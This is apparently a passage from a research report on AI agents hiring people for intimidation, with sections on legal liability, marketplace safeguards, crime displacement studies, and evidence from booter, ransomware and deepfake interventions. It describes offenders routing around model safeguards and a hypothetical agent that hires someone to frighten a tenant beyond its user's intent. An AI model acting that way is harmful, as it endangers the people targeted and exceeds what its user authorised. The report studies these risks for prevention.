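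Mehta and Deshkumar sorted the suspicious listings into six classes, including fake accounts, impersonation at job interviews and reconnaissance. The classes add up to 35 listings, but the paper's test of its screening rules covers 51. The reconnaissance class is broad enough to include requests to telephone a public library about its opening hours and to photograph a glacier. The listing most relevant to intimidation was a request for a worker to find a named individual in San Francisco and make contact in person. Its purpose is unknown and could be innocent.

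The median price across all the listings was $25 per worker. If visits cost about that much, visiting 1,000 people would cost $25,000, while messaging them all would cost almost nothing. An offender would therefore probably save visits for the few people who mattered most or who had begun to waver. This helps designers, who should have far fewer visits than messages to check.

### How human recruiters divide the work

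Criminals already hire strangers to commit violence without using AI agents. Europol, the European Union's police agency, calls this violence as a service. eucrim's *Europol Tackles Violence-as-a-Service* describes young people who carry out threats, assaults or killings for a fee, often on instructions received online. Europol set up a taskforce on it in April 2025, and Euronews (2026) reported that in its first year the taskforce identified more than 1,400 people linked to such violence.

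ASIS International's *Violence as a Service Recruits Young People* describes the four roles in Europol's analysis. The instigator orders and pays for the crime, usually from another country. The recruiter finds someone to commit it through encrypted messages or gaming platforms. The enabler arranges the tools, contacts and money, and the perpetrator carries out the attack. They are often in different countries, so the police in any one country may see only part of the script.

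According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Creates “Violence-as-a-Service” Taskforce*, the recruits shield the organisers from investigation, and recruiters disguise the work with coded language, memes and tasks that resemble a game, while appealing to young people's need to belong. But someone who commits an assault must know what they are doing by the time they do it, however the first message described it. Intimidation is easier to disguise right to the end, because a visit can frighten the victim without the visitor doing anything violent.

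An agent could plausibly take over the recruiter's conversations and hold many of them at once. A marketplace already does some of the enabler's work by finding workers and handling the payment. But this is an analogy, and the evidence here includes no proven case in which an agent replaced the recruiter in a violent or intimidating offence. The Brussels Times' *Europol arrests expose 'violence-as-a-service' networks in Spain, France, Morocco* (2026) reported that the arrests Europol announced in October 2026 were of five people suspected of organising and recruiting for serious violence.

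### Workers who don't know

In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that agents will soon plan crimes and hire people for the physical parts, and that nobody may then be legally responsible. An agent has no legal personality and can't have criminal intent. Each hired worker may know about only one harmless task. The user may not have intended a crime, and the developer may not have foreseen it.

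English law already recognises the "innocent agent", a person who unknowingly carries out a crime for someone else. (The term has nothing to do with AI agents.) In an old case that Krook cites, Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders, not his wife, of murder. If an offender used an AI agent to send an unsuspecting worker to a witness's door, the same reasoning would make the offender responsible and excuse the worker.

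Krook assesses the liability of the user, AI agent, developer and worker in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook finds clear liability in one, no liability in nine, and liability that depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten. This count makes the gap in liability look larger than it is, because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which can't be liable in any scenario. Another concerns a user who may well be guilty but can't be identified, a problem that calls for better records more than for a new offence.

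For deliberate intimidation, the gap is narrower still. The offender intends to frighten the victim, and using an agent and a stranger doesn't change that. Krook accepts that a user who deliberately has an agent commit a crime is liable, but suggests that helpers would generally escape prosecution if the crime never went ahead. In England and Wales, however, the Serious Crime Act 2007 already makes it an offence to intentionally encourage or assist a crime, even if nobody commits it. A user who paid for a frightening visit could therefore be guilty even if the marketplace cancelled it.

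The argument is stronger when an agent goes further than its user wanted. Suppose a landlord tells an agent to get a tenant to leave, intending it to make lawful offers, and the agent hires someone to frighten the tenant. Krook relies on a 1980s ruling that made people liable for a further crime they had foreseen as possible. The UK Supreme Court rejected that test in *R v Jogee* (2016), holding that foresight is only evidence of intent. Convicting the landlord as an accomplice would therefore be harder under present law than Krook's account implies, which makes the gap wider in this case.

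Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where a risk is common knowledge, so prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent. Users would also commit an offence by knowingly bypassing an AI model's safety measures, and developers would face strict liability for society-wide harms. Krook rejects punishing the agents themselves, because anyone could start a new copy.

Strict liability for workers seems a mistake. Workers have the least information, and on RentAHuman they often couldn't tell whether they were dealing with an agent. Mehta and Deshkumar found that the poster-type field was set to "human" on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99 from software channels. Strict liability would also give a worker who realised afterwards what the job had been for a good reason not to tell the police. Krook points out that investigators may already be tempted to blame the worker, who may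 be the only person they can find.

But if ignorance always excused the worker, offenders could hire people who don't ask questions. Krook notes that deliberately avoiding the truth may already count as a guilty state of mind, and thinks courts may develop a duty for workers to take reasonable care. That duty would be fairer than strict liability because it would excuse someone who takes a drink to a stranger in a public place, which isn't careless, but not someone who accepts extra money to stand silently outside a house at night without asking why.

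### Safeguards for the victim and the worker

| Safeguard | Who would run it | Steps it affects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling workers the purpose | Marketplace | Delivery in person, showing ability | The payer may lie |
| Screening linked jobs | Marketplace | Delivery in person, showing ability | Each marketplace sees only its own jobs |
| Verifying payers | Marketplace, payment company | Any step that involves hiring | Stolen identities |
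| Recipient controls | Messaging service, marketplace | Delivery, follow-up | Public posts |
| Limits on repeated contact | Messaging service, agent's developer | Follow-up | One message may be enough |

Telling workers the purpose of a job gives them a chance to refuse. Mehta and Deshkumar want marketplaces to show whether software posted a listing and to warn workers about risky kinds of task. Those labels are worth having, but an intimidator will give a false purpose, and a worker can't easily check it. A more useful safeguard would be for the marketplace to ask the person the worker is going to meet whether they expect the visit. It could do this before releasing the job, using contact details it found itself. This would protect the victim even when the worker believed the false purpose. It would also spoil some surprises, and people who deliver court papers would need an exemption.

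Mehta and Deshkumar tested screening by writing seven simple rules and applying them to their 303 listings. The rules flagged 52, of which they judged only one to be harmless. This result makes the rules look more accurate than they are, because they wrote the rules after labelling the same listings and didn't count obvious spam as a false alarm. None of the rules looks for a request to find or approach a particular person. Most look for signs of fraud, such as very low-paid tasks open to many workers, but an intimidator may need only one worker for one task.

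A marketplace could instead link jobs by the person or address they concern. A request to confirm where somebody lives and a request to deliver something there may both look harmless until a reviewer sees them together, as with the split tasks described earlier. Linking by the poster's name would work badly, since one account used three names for its 20 listings. Mehta and Deshkumar found 55 groups of nearly identical titles, so linking by similar wording would raise many false alarms. Private addresses are probably the best link, but the marketplace would have to delete them soon afterwards to avoid building a list of where vulnerable people live.

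Payers have had to prove less than workers. YeckehZaare found that 31 per cent of listings asked workers for proof of identity and 37 per cent asked for photographs. In an intimidation job, a photograph of the victim's front door, taken to prove the job was done, could itself become part of the threat. It would be fairer to identify the payer. Only 13 of the 303 listings in the February study set a price in cryptocurrency, so ordinary payment checks might cover most jobs. They would also help with Krook's unknown user. But payment checks fail if workers do the job before anyone pays. A researcher on the February study followed an Instagram page as a listing asked, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Marketplaces should therefore identify payers before they can post.

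Recipient controls can defeat a threat completely if they keep the demand from arriving. But a victim who blocks every unknown sender may miss a real warning, so a trusted person should still check the blocked messages, as in the stalking script. No inbox setting would have helped Shambaugh, because the attack was on a public page. The site hosting it would have had to act. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, so that a public record would remain. Hiding an attack from search results while preserving a copy would serve a victim better than deleting it.

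A limit on repeated contact wouldn't have helped him either, since one post did the damage. It is better suited to an agent that keeps writing after its target stops answering. The limit should count attempts to reach the same person across all of an operator's accounts, because an agent can easily write under several names. A debt collector or a journalist sometimes has to write more than once, so the limit could allow a few messages and then block any more until the recipient replies.

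## What happened when opportunities for physical crime were removed

Identifying payers may stop an intimidator from hiring someone to make a visit, but he can still make it himself. Every safeguard suggested so far leaves the offender some alternative like this. Since the 1970s, criminologists have studied how real offenders respond to new safeguards, mostly locks, cameras and police patrols. None of these offenders had an AI agent, so the findings apply to agents only by analogy.

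### Six ways for crime to move

In 1976 Thomas Reppetto described five forms of displacement, in which offenders change the place, time, target, method or type of crime. Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added a sixth, in which new people take over from offenders who have stopped. The examples below come from two reviews. Hesseling's *Displacement* (1994) covers 55 studies, and *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from the British security research centre CREST, covers studies published up to March 2021.

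| What changes | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Spatial | After four London Underground stations got cameras, some thefts and robberies moved to stations without them |
| Time | Temporal | After Detroit imposed a night curfew on juveniles, the share of crime that happened in the afternoon rose from 13 to 22 per cent |
| Target | Target | After New York buses began requiring the exact fare, bus robberies fell by 98 per cent but subway robberies grew faster |
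| Method | Tactical | After London post offices installed screens, robbers more often threatened staff with guns from behind them |
| Type of crime | Offence or functional | After a Dutch city acted against theft from cars, some offenders apparently turned to bicycle theft and shoplifting |
| Offender | Perpetrator | After Rotterdam's port tightened security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking |

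Barr and Pease also distinguished benign displacement, which leaves people better off, from malign displacement, which leaves them worse off. Displacement is benign when a burglar takes up shoplifting, for example. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing counts displacement as malign if it leads to more serious crimes, concentrates crime on fewer victims or moves it to more vulnerable people. When German banks improved their security, for instance, robbers turned to drugstores and other businesses and used more violence, perhaps because owners resisted more than bank clerks did.

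Prevention can also reduce crime that it doesn't directly target, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attributed this to offenders being unsure how far the extra risk extends or underestimating what the crime is now worth. In northern England, a bus company put real or dummy cameras on five of its 80 double-deckers, and vandalism fell across the whole fleet. Most children apparently believed that most buses had cameras. The company had also publicised the scheme and visited schools, so the fall wasn't due to the cameras alone.

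### Must a blocked offender go elsewhere?

On the rational choice view, an offender who is blocked moves only if the alternative is worth the extra effort and risk. Someone who takes an alarm clock from a hotel room probably won't search for another hotel that leaves its clocks unsecured. If displacement were always complete, reducing opportunities would be pointless, but Hesseling identified three assumptions behind that view: that offenders' demand for crime is fixed, that they can switch easily between crimes, and that they never run out of targets.

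Published defenses of the pessimistic view of displacement are hard to find. Barnes, in *Defining and Optimizing Displacement*, observed that supporters of situational prevention had been writing both sides of the debate. Supporters evidently still think the public needs convincing, because the European Crime Prevention Network's *Does crime prevented mean crime displaced?* (2022) is part of a "mythbuster" series.

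Some of the best evidence that demand isn't fixed comes from outside crime. When England and Wales gradually removed carbon monoxide from household gas, suicides fell and people didn't switch to other methods. Hesseling mentions a later review that did find some switching after other restrictions, so even this evidence is mixed.

Interviews with burglars suggest that some offend elsewhere when they are blocked and others give up. Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright asked 128 imprisoned burglars what they did when they couldn't complete a burglary. Nearly half said that this had never happened to them. Of the rest, 43 per cent said they offended elsewhere, 41 per cent said they gave up, at least for a time, and 16 per cent said it depended. So roughly a quarter of everyone interviewed said they offended elsewhere.

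Barnes says that Bennett and Wright counted burglars as displaced only if they would normally commit another offence the same day. A man who went home and tried again the next night would count as having given up. Dutch burglars in a similar study were more persistent. Of those who had failed to break into a house, 72 per cent said they had chosen another target. When asked what they would do if they couldn't complete a burglary, a quarter said they would use a different method, and only 4 per cent said they would stop altogether. But these were experienced offenders, and a teenager who tries car doors on the way home might be much easier to discourage.

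### How often crime moved

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention. Many of these evaluations checked for displacement or diffusion in several ways, so Guerette and Bowers counted the checks separately. They found signs of displacement in 26 per cent and of diffusion in 27 per cent. The breakdown below is from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*. (It adds up to 572 checks, although the guide's appendix gives 574.)

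| Form | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Type of crime | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Method | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Time | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

In this review's 300 checks for anything other than a change of place, displacement was more common (84 checks, or 28 per cent) than diffusion (52 checks, or 17 per cent). Most people who cite the review quote the bottom row, where the two look equally common only because the checks for a change of place are included. The 300 checks are more relevant to a safeguard on an AI agent, because an offender who loses the use of an agent is more likely to change method or target than location.

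Tactical displacement is the form that matters most for AI tools, but researchers checked for it only 49 times and found it in 11 of those checks. If every check were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 36 per cent. Several may have come from the same evaluation, which would make the estimate even less certain. The table also has no row for a change of offender, which is a serious gap for anyone worried that agents will let unskilled people commit crimes that used to require experts.

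The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns readers to treat the percentages as a general guide. Two reviewers recorded whether each result was consistent with displacement or diffusion, which does not show that prevention caused the change. Many of the evaluations also had weak designs.

Guerette and Bowers could measure how much crime moved, not just how often, in only 13 studies. They used a ratio called the weighted displacement quotient. When crime moved to nearby places, the increase there was smaller on average than the reduction where prevention took place. But this analysis covered only changes of place, so it doesn't show that displacement to other methods is also partial.

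Earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. Of the 33 studies in John Eck's 1993 review, 30 found little or no displacement and only three found a lot. Hesseling reviewed 55 studies and found no displacement in 22 and some in the other 33, but reported that it was never complete.

Some of the studies in Hesseling's review are hard to reconcile with that last claim. In one, New York sent 100 extra police officers to a precinct, and the researcher concluded that a rise in crime in a neighbouring area had offset the fall in the precinct. In another, reported offences in Washington fell by 4,039 during a police campaign while those in the suburbs rose by 1,818, but the researchers concluded that crime had not moved. They may have had good reasons, but Hesseling relied on each study's own conclusion, and few researchers had measured how much crime was displaced.

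Policing studies provide somewhat firmer evidence about whether crime moves elsewhere. Researchers pooled 16 evaluations of police work concentrated on small areas and compared each area, and its surroundings, with places that had received no extra attention. They reported odds ratios, where a figure above 1 means that crime fell relative to the comparison area. The ratio was between 1.15 and 1.39 for the targeted areas, depending on which results the researchers took from each evaluation, and between 1.04 and 1.14 for their surroundings. The lower figure for the surroundings is indistinguishable from no change, so these studies give good reason to doubt that crime simply moves nearby, but weaker reason to expect surrounding areas to benefit. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, which covers 43 studies of larger areas, also found that displacement was uncommon.

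CREST's figures look quite different. Of 69 studies that looked for displacement, 38 found some, which is 55 per cent. The main reason may be that CREST counted studies and Guerette and Bowers counted checks. If each check has a 26 per cent chance of finding displacement, a study that makes three independent checks has a 59 per cent chance of finding it at least once:

1 − 0.74³ = 59 per cent

CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that looked for diffusion found it. But researchers may be more likely to look for diffusion when they have already noticed a fall in crime nearby. CREST mentions only three studies that found a change of method, two of burglary and one of piracy, so the evidence on tactical displacement is limited.

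### Locks for some cars and locks for all

A steering column lock stops a thief from steering a parked car without the key. Manufacturers in Britain agreed to fit these locks to new cars, and by 1971 every new car had one. Webb (1994) reports in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* that new cars' share of thefts fell from 20.9 per cent in 1969 to 5.1 per cent in 1973, but the risk to older cars nearly doubled. Total vehicle thefts rose by 42 per cent over those four years.

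West Germany required locks on nearly all cars and motorcycles, old as well as new, by the middle of 1962, so thieves couldn't simply choose an older car. Vehicle thefts in 1963 were 20 per cent lower than in 1960, and the number of thefts per vehicle kept falling for several years. Webb suggests that some thieves turned to mopeds, many of which were too slow for the rule to cover. Germany therefore had some displacement too, but not enough to cancel out the fall in thefts.

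*Steering column locks and car theft*, the original British study, concluded that owners would benefit properly only if the whole class of cars were secured at once. The same problem would arise if one AI company's model refused a request that several comparable models accept. Misuse of that model might fall sharply while total misuse barely changed.

Electronic immobilisers, which prevent a thief from starting the engine without the key, are a later example. Morgan, Shaw and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing criminal opportunity*, studied seven countries and estimated that immobilisers took eight to 14 years to reach half of all vehicles. In Australia, thefts kept rising until 2001 because many cars were still unprotected. In the five years after half of vehicles had immobilisers, recorded thefts fell by 34 to 46 per cent in every country.

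Other things were also reducing crime in those years. Thefts in England and Wales had already fallen by a third in the five years before the halfway mark. Morgan and colleagues tentatively estimated that immobilisers accounted for between a quarter and a half of the fall in vehicle thefts there. They also found malign tactical displacement, in which some of the remaining thieves broke into houses for car keys or robbed drivers.

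Software can spread much faster than new cars. In 2013 Apple introduced a lock that makes a stolen iPhone hard to reactivate, and nearly 80 per cent of iPhones had the new operating system within three months. Recorded thefts from the person in England and Wales, a category that includes many phone thefts, rose by 7 per cent in the year before the lock was introduced and fell by 24 per cent in the year after. Morgan and colleagues left open whether thieves took other items instead. But the example suggests that AI developers could avoid the long delay that weakened car security, because they can update a model for all its users at once. They can't update models that people have already downloaded, which are the equivalent of the older cars.

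In some cases, researchers looked for displacement and found none. In 1971 Sweden began requiring identification from anyone who paid by cheque. Cheque forgeries fell, and the researchers saw no rise in other crimes that forgers might have turned to. In New Jersey, a telephone company let customers in 57 areas see who was calling or record the number of the last caller. Complaints about nuisance calls fell by at least a quarter within a year, and obscene calls didn't move to the 155 areas without the service. Both measures removed the offender's anonymity, so the results are encouraging for checks on who operates an agent. But both date from a time when a forger or an obscene caller had few other ways to reach so many people.

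### Who moves and who gives up

Three things largely determine whether an offender moves: motivation, familiarity with the alternatives, and whether good alternatives are close by.

Roger Matthews's two studies of street prostitution in London show that the effect of removing opportunities depends on motivation. In Finsbury Park, the police patrolled more, the authorities closed roads, and the trade almost disappeared. Many of the women had come in by train for the day because prostitution was an easy way to earn money, and they stopped when it was no longer easy. In another part of London, where the women were more committed, a similar approach moved the trade to other streets and hours.

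Addiction strengthens the motivation to offend, but less reliably than people tend to assume. Paul Cromwell and colleagues studied 30 active burglars who were addicted to drugs. When a dog or a watchful neighbour put them off, they sometimes found another house, but just as often they borrowed money, shoplifted or sold something of their own. Shoplifting is still displacement, but it is usually less serious than burglary.

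The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing expects people who offend for money to turn to other opportunities more readily than people who offend out of emotion, whose behaviour depends heavily on the situation. That seems right for a fight outside a pub but wrong for a stalker, whose emotion is directed at one person and may last for years, so a designer shouldn't rely much on emotional offenders giving up when they are blocked.

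Offenders prefer places, targets and methods they already know. The less they know about an alternative, the less likely they are to adopt it, a pattern Eck called familiarity decay. Displaced crime should therefore usually appear close to the original site. Similarly, a cheque forger won't automatically become a credit card fraudster, because the new crime requires different skills and early attempts are more likely to fail.

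An AI agent could weaken this barrier by explaining an unfamiliar method or carrying it out, so the offender no longer has to learn it from friends or by trial and error. This is an inference from the theory, but it suggests that the 22 per cent found for changes of method may be an underestimate for offenders who still have a capable agent. An offender who has lost the only agent they know how to use might be easier to discourage.

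Barnes argues from familiarity decay that prevention should force offenders to change as much as possible. If it requires only a small adjustment, offenders may learn a new technique at a comfortable pace and become more capable than before. Barnes does not test this advice, but it favours a safeguard that protects a step on which the rest of the crime depends over one that an offender can defeat by rewording a request.

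For offenders to switch to another crime, it also has to offer a similar reward for similar effort. From 1980, West Germany fined motorcyclists who rode without a helmet, so police could easily spot a thief who hadn't brought one. Within six years, the number of motorcycle thefts fell by around 100,000, while car thefts rose only slightly. Although nobody had made cars harder to steal, they were evidently a poor substitute for many of these thieves. The law was meant to prevent head injuries, but it also reduced theft by adding a task, bringing a helmet, to the preparation step of the crime.

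When an opportunity is removed, even a determined offender may be left with only a worse method. In the post office case, robberies fell from 266 in 1982 to 21 in 1985, although failed attempts increased. Paul Ekblom, who studied the screens, thought that threatening somebody through a screen put the robber at a psychological disadvantage. Counting displaced attempts would have understated the screens' success, though being threatened with a gun is frightening even if the robber leaves with nothing.

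### What the evaluations could miss

The effects of prevention can change over time, and many evaluations end too soon to measure the change. In 1965 New York more than doubled its transit police and put the extra officers on the subway at night. Robberies fell during the day as well as at night, a clear case of diffusion, but the daytime benefit wore off after about eight months.

Displacement can also be delayed. Researchers found that after gates closed off the alleys behind houses, burglars eventually began getting in through the front more often, though total burglary still fell substantially. Detecting both effects required an evaluation that ran long enough to see the change of method and counted burglaries by every route.

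Most researchers also look for displacement just outside the protected area, which makes sense if familiarity decay is right. But a few dozen displaced crimes scattered across a city would not be noticeable in its normal crime figures. Barnes adds that evaluators and journals may favour successful projects, and that many studies are too small to detect displacement. No study can completely rule out displacement, because it can take at least six forms, often several at once.

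Evaluations can also overestimate displacement. If burglary rises in the next district, the cause may be new houses, more offenders or a general upward trend. Few evaluations include interviews with offenders, which could help to separate these explanations.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that some switching may be undetectable. Offenders may move to places with no available data, to crimes that are very rarely reported, such as shoplifting, or to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. Nearly any evaluation of door locks would have counted a burglar who switched to online fraud as a success.

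## What happened when online services and AI tools were restricted

Online offenders are often easier to track than burglars because researchers can count attacks on websites around the world and see when a closed service reopens under a new name. They have used such records to study what happened when police seized services that sell attacks, when police and others acted against ransomware groups, and when a major site for sexual deepfakes closed.

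### Seizing services that sell attacks

A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood somebody's internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Access costs about $20 a month and requires little technical skill. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game.

In December 2022, American, British and Dutch police seized 49 web addresses belonging to 48 booters, roughly half of those in business. Police seized another 13 addresses in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Assessing the Aftermath*, using four sets of attack records. Two came from decoy machines that booters tried to use in their attacks, one from a security company, and one from the totals that booters publish to attract customers. For each set, the researchers used the long-term trend and the time of year to estimate how many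 attacks to expect each week, then compared the estimate with the actual number.

After the first wave of seizures, attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent but recovered within about six weeks. The second wave had no clear effect. The fall after the first wave may overstate the effect of the seizures, because two of the four sets also showed a significant fall at Christmas 2021, when there were no seizures.

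Owners brought back 25 of the 48 booters seized in the first wave, typically within a day, and all 11 from the second. The reopened sites got 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the old ones, but the number of attacks still recovered. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, a blog post about the same research, attributes this to various smaller services. Counting only visits to the seized booters would therefore have made the operation look like a lasting success.

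*Booting the Booters*, by Collier, Thomas and colleagues, had applied a similar model to earlier interventions. The table combines its results with those for the two later waves.

| Intervention | Date | Fall in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closed its market for booters | October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police took down one large booter | April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
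| The FBI seized 15 web addresses and announced three arrests | December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| Police seized 49 addresses | December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seized 13 addresses | May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

For the earlier interventions, Collier and colleagues looked for periods when attacks fell well below the number the model predicted, then matched those periods to events in the news. Some matches could be coincidences, but the differences between countries make that less likely. After the April 2018 takedown, attacks fell in the United States and Germany but did not fall significantly in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

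The December 2018 seizures also seem to have caused tactical displacement. The number of attacks that the decoy machines could detect stopped growing, but the booters' own attack totals rose again from March. The researchers think that booters had switched to a different type of attack.

The cheapest intervention, a run of search adverts, did surprisingly well. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought adverts that warned people searching for booters that the attacks were illegal. During that time, attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American targets grew faster than before. Attacks on British targets began growing again in August. Vu and colleagues put the cost at a few thousand pounds and note that similar adverts elsewhere in Europe had mixed results. By contrast, *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing* (Collier,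 Thomas and colleagues, 2021) found that arresting and sentencing leading figures had little lasting effect. An AI provider could show a similar warning when a model refuses a request, but nobody has shown that this would work.

### Acting against ransomware groups

Ransomware groups lock an organisation's files and demand payment to unlock them. Many also steal copies and use a public "leak page" to name victims who don't pay. In *What To Do Against Ransomware?*, Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues used these pages to follow 134 groups and 12,250 victims up to March 2024. They identified 29 interventions, most of them by police and other government bodies. The interventions included arrests, sanctions, frozen cryptocurrency, free tools for unlocking files and takedowns of leak pages.

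Twelve of the interventions came after the group had already stopped or rebranded. After the other 17, the group continued in eight cases, stopped in seven and rebranded in two. The eight continuations involve only six groups, because Cl0p and LockBit each appear twice.

Meurs and colleagues concluded that interventions have a significant impact. Their statistical test showed only that the number of groups that stopped was greater than zero, so it doesn't measure how many would have stopped anyway. Many might have, since the average type of ransomware lasted 70 days in 2022.

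Leak pages also don't show where members go when a group stops, so the group's end counts as a success in the study even if its members join another group. The researchers found no statistically significant fall in victims among the groups that continued. Cl0p listed 66 victims before the 2021 arrests and 464 afterwards, but the two periods differ in length, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

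Takedowns look the most promising. Groups stopped after five of the eight interventions that included a takedown, and after two of the nine that didn't. This is weak evidence that takedowns work, because there were few cases and police chose which groups to pursue, but it is a reason to study them further.

### Closing a deepfake site

The TAKE IT DOWN Act made it a federal crime in the United States to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House of Representatives passed it on 28 April 2025. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after losing a service provider, though nobody has confirmed that the vote caused the closure.

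In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) examined what happened on three other sites. Activity might already have been rising, so they couldn't just compare the months before and after. Instead, they built a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without the vote and the closure.

Each site had sections for deepfakes and sections for other pornography. For each deepfake section, the researchers found the mixture of other sections that had most closely followed its weekly activity before the vote. The expected activity in week *t* is then

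expected activity = w₁ × section 1 + w₂ × section 2 + … + wₙ × section n

where the weights are fixed, none is negative, and they add up to one. If the real figure pulls away from the expected one after the vote, the gap is the estimated effect.

A gap can also arise by chance, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each comparison section as if the vote had affected that section instead. They ranked the sections by how much worse the estimate fitted after the vote than before. An effect is more convincing if the deepfake section ranks first among many.

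| Site and measure | Average weekly gap over 23 weeks | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfake posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Site A, newly active deepfake contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Site B, AI-generated posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Site B, newly active AI contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Site B, posts labelled as fakes | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Site B, posts labelled as celebrities | −65 | 8th of 48 |
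| 4chan, posts in a section for requests | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Five of the seven measures rose more than chance would easily explain, although ranking first of ten is fairly weak evidence. An outage had also taken 4chan offline until three days before the vote. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's requests section, 86 per cent asked for a sexual deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, colleagues and classmates.

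The study shows that deepfake activity rose on other sites, but it provides weaker evidence that this activity came from MrDeepfakes. On site A, the rise began in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Site A gained about 2,550 more newly active contributors than expected over the 23 weeks, while earlier research had counted 1,880 contributors in MrDeepfakes' whole history. Some people may be counted twice in the 2,550, but MrDeepfakes' closure can hardly explain the whole increase. Better image generators could have increased deepfakes everywhere, and a comparison with ordinary pornography wouldn't have accounted for that.

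The study was also a weak test of enforcement. It ended in September 2025, and the Act gave platforms until May 2026 to set up a removal process. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no evidence that the sites were removing material.

### Safeguards on one model among many

Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video Deepfake Abuse* that safeguards on major video models reduce the total amount of abuse, because many offenders are teenagers with little skill who won't go to much trouble. They therefore reject the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument that these safeguards are pointless if some open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, already make sexual deepfakes.

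They do not measure the total directly. One of their analogies is piracy, where research found that removing links to pirated films and music from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined people could still find the pirated copies.

They also compare three generations of an open image generator. The developer filtered adult material out of the training data for the second generation. On the main site for sharing such models, three searches for sexual images returned 128 results for that generation, against at least 179,000 for the first and 300,000 for the third. But anyone disappointed by the second generation could keep using the first, so the comparison shows less misuse of one model without showing that misuse fell overall. It also counts all sexual images, whether or not they show a real person.

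A later episode supports the argument better. In late December 2025 people began using the image editor in Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised pictures of other people without their consent. They made up to 7,751 an hour. Open models had been able to make such pictures for years, so a surge of this size suggests that many of these people had not bothered to make them until a popular product made it easy, though some may have switched from other tools.

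But a restriction can also provoke an organised response. In May 2025 the same sharing site banned models designed to imitate real people. Users then archived more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another site, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

### Why the results differ

Offenders can rebuild some things much more easily than others. A booter's owner can buy a new web address and copy the old site in hours, but customers still have to find the new site. A ransomware group needs a reputation for unlocking files after payment, because victims who doubt this are less likely to pay. A group that changes its name may therefore lose money unless it reveals its old one.

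The effect of a restriction also depends on how committed its targets are. After the first wave of seizures, some booter owners tried to sell their software or looked for freelance work. The second wave mostly hit owners who had returned after an earlier seizure, and all of them returned again. If the first restriction drives out the least committed people, the next will probably achieve less.

In the deepfake case, enforcement was weak and users had good substitutes. Sites A and B were already larger than MrDeepfakes, and much of their material was free. Booter customers seem to have known fewer alternatives, since 75 per cent of the internet addresses that visited a seized booter visited only one.

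The cases differ in all these ways at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

### Whether the older findings apply to agents

The studies of physical crime may understate displacement among offenders with a capable agent, because the agent can make an unfamiliar method easy. How much depends on whether a safeguard takes away the agent or only blocks one of its actions. If a bank stops a payment, the agent can look for another route, but if the developer closes the offender's account, the offender first has to find another agent.

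Suppose safeguards block 100 offenders, to use an invented number. Sixty will spend up to an hour looking for an alternative, 30 will spend up to ten hours, and ten will spend as long as it takes. If the alternative takes five hours by hand, 40 will continue. If an agent cuts the time to half an hour, all 100 will continue. If they have lost the agent and need three hours to get another one working, 40 will continue. If somebody sells a ready-made replacement that takes ten minutes to set up, all 100 will continue, even if it uses a somewhat worse model.

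The booter studies contain some evidence that people will make little effort to get around a restriction. Collier and colleagues report that after PayPal closed the accounts of booters, one large booter accepted Bitcoin instead, but only 11 per cent of its PayPal customers switched, even though they already used the site. Some of the others may have gone to a competitor.

Ordinary software can also keep repeating an action that no longer works. Vu and colleagues found that one customer's system was still requesting attacks from a booter months after it was seized, apparently because nobody had noticed that the requests were failing. An agent might have noticed the failure and looked for another supplier, so there is good reason to be careful about applying results from older tools to agents.

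### How good the substitutes are

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones vary with the test.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Two open models on 3 December 2026 | 93 and 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of task a model can complete | About 4.4 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity tasks | 6–7 months |
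| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| The same | Private tests | 8–10 months |

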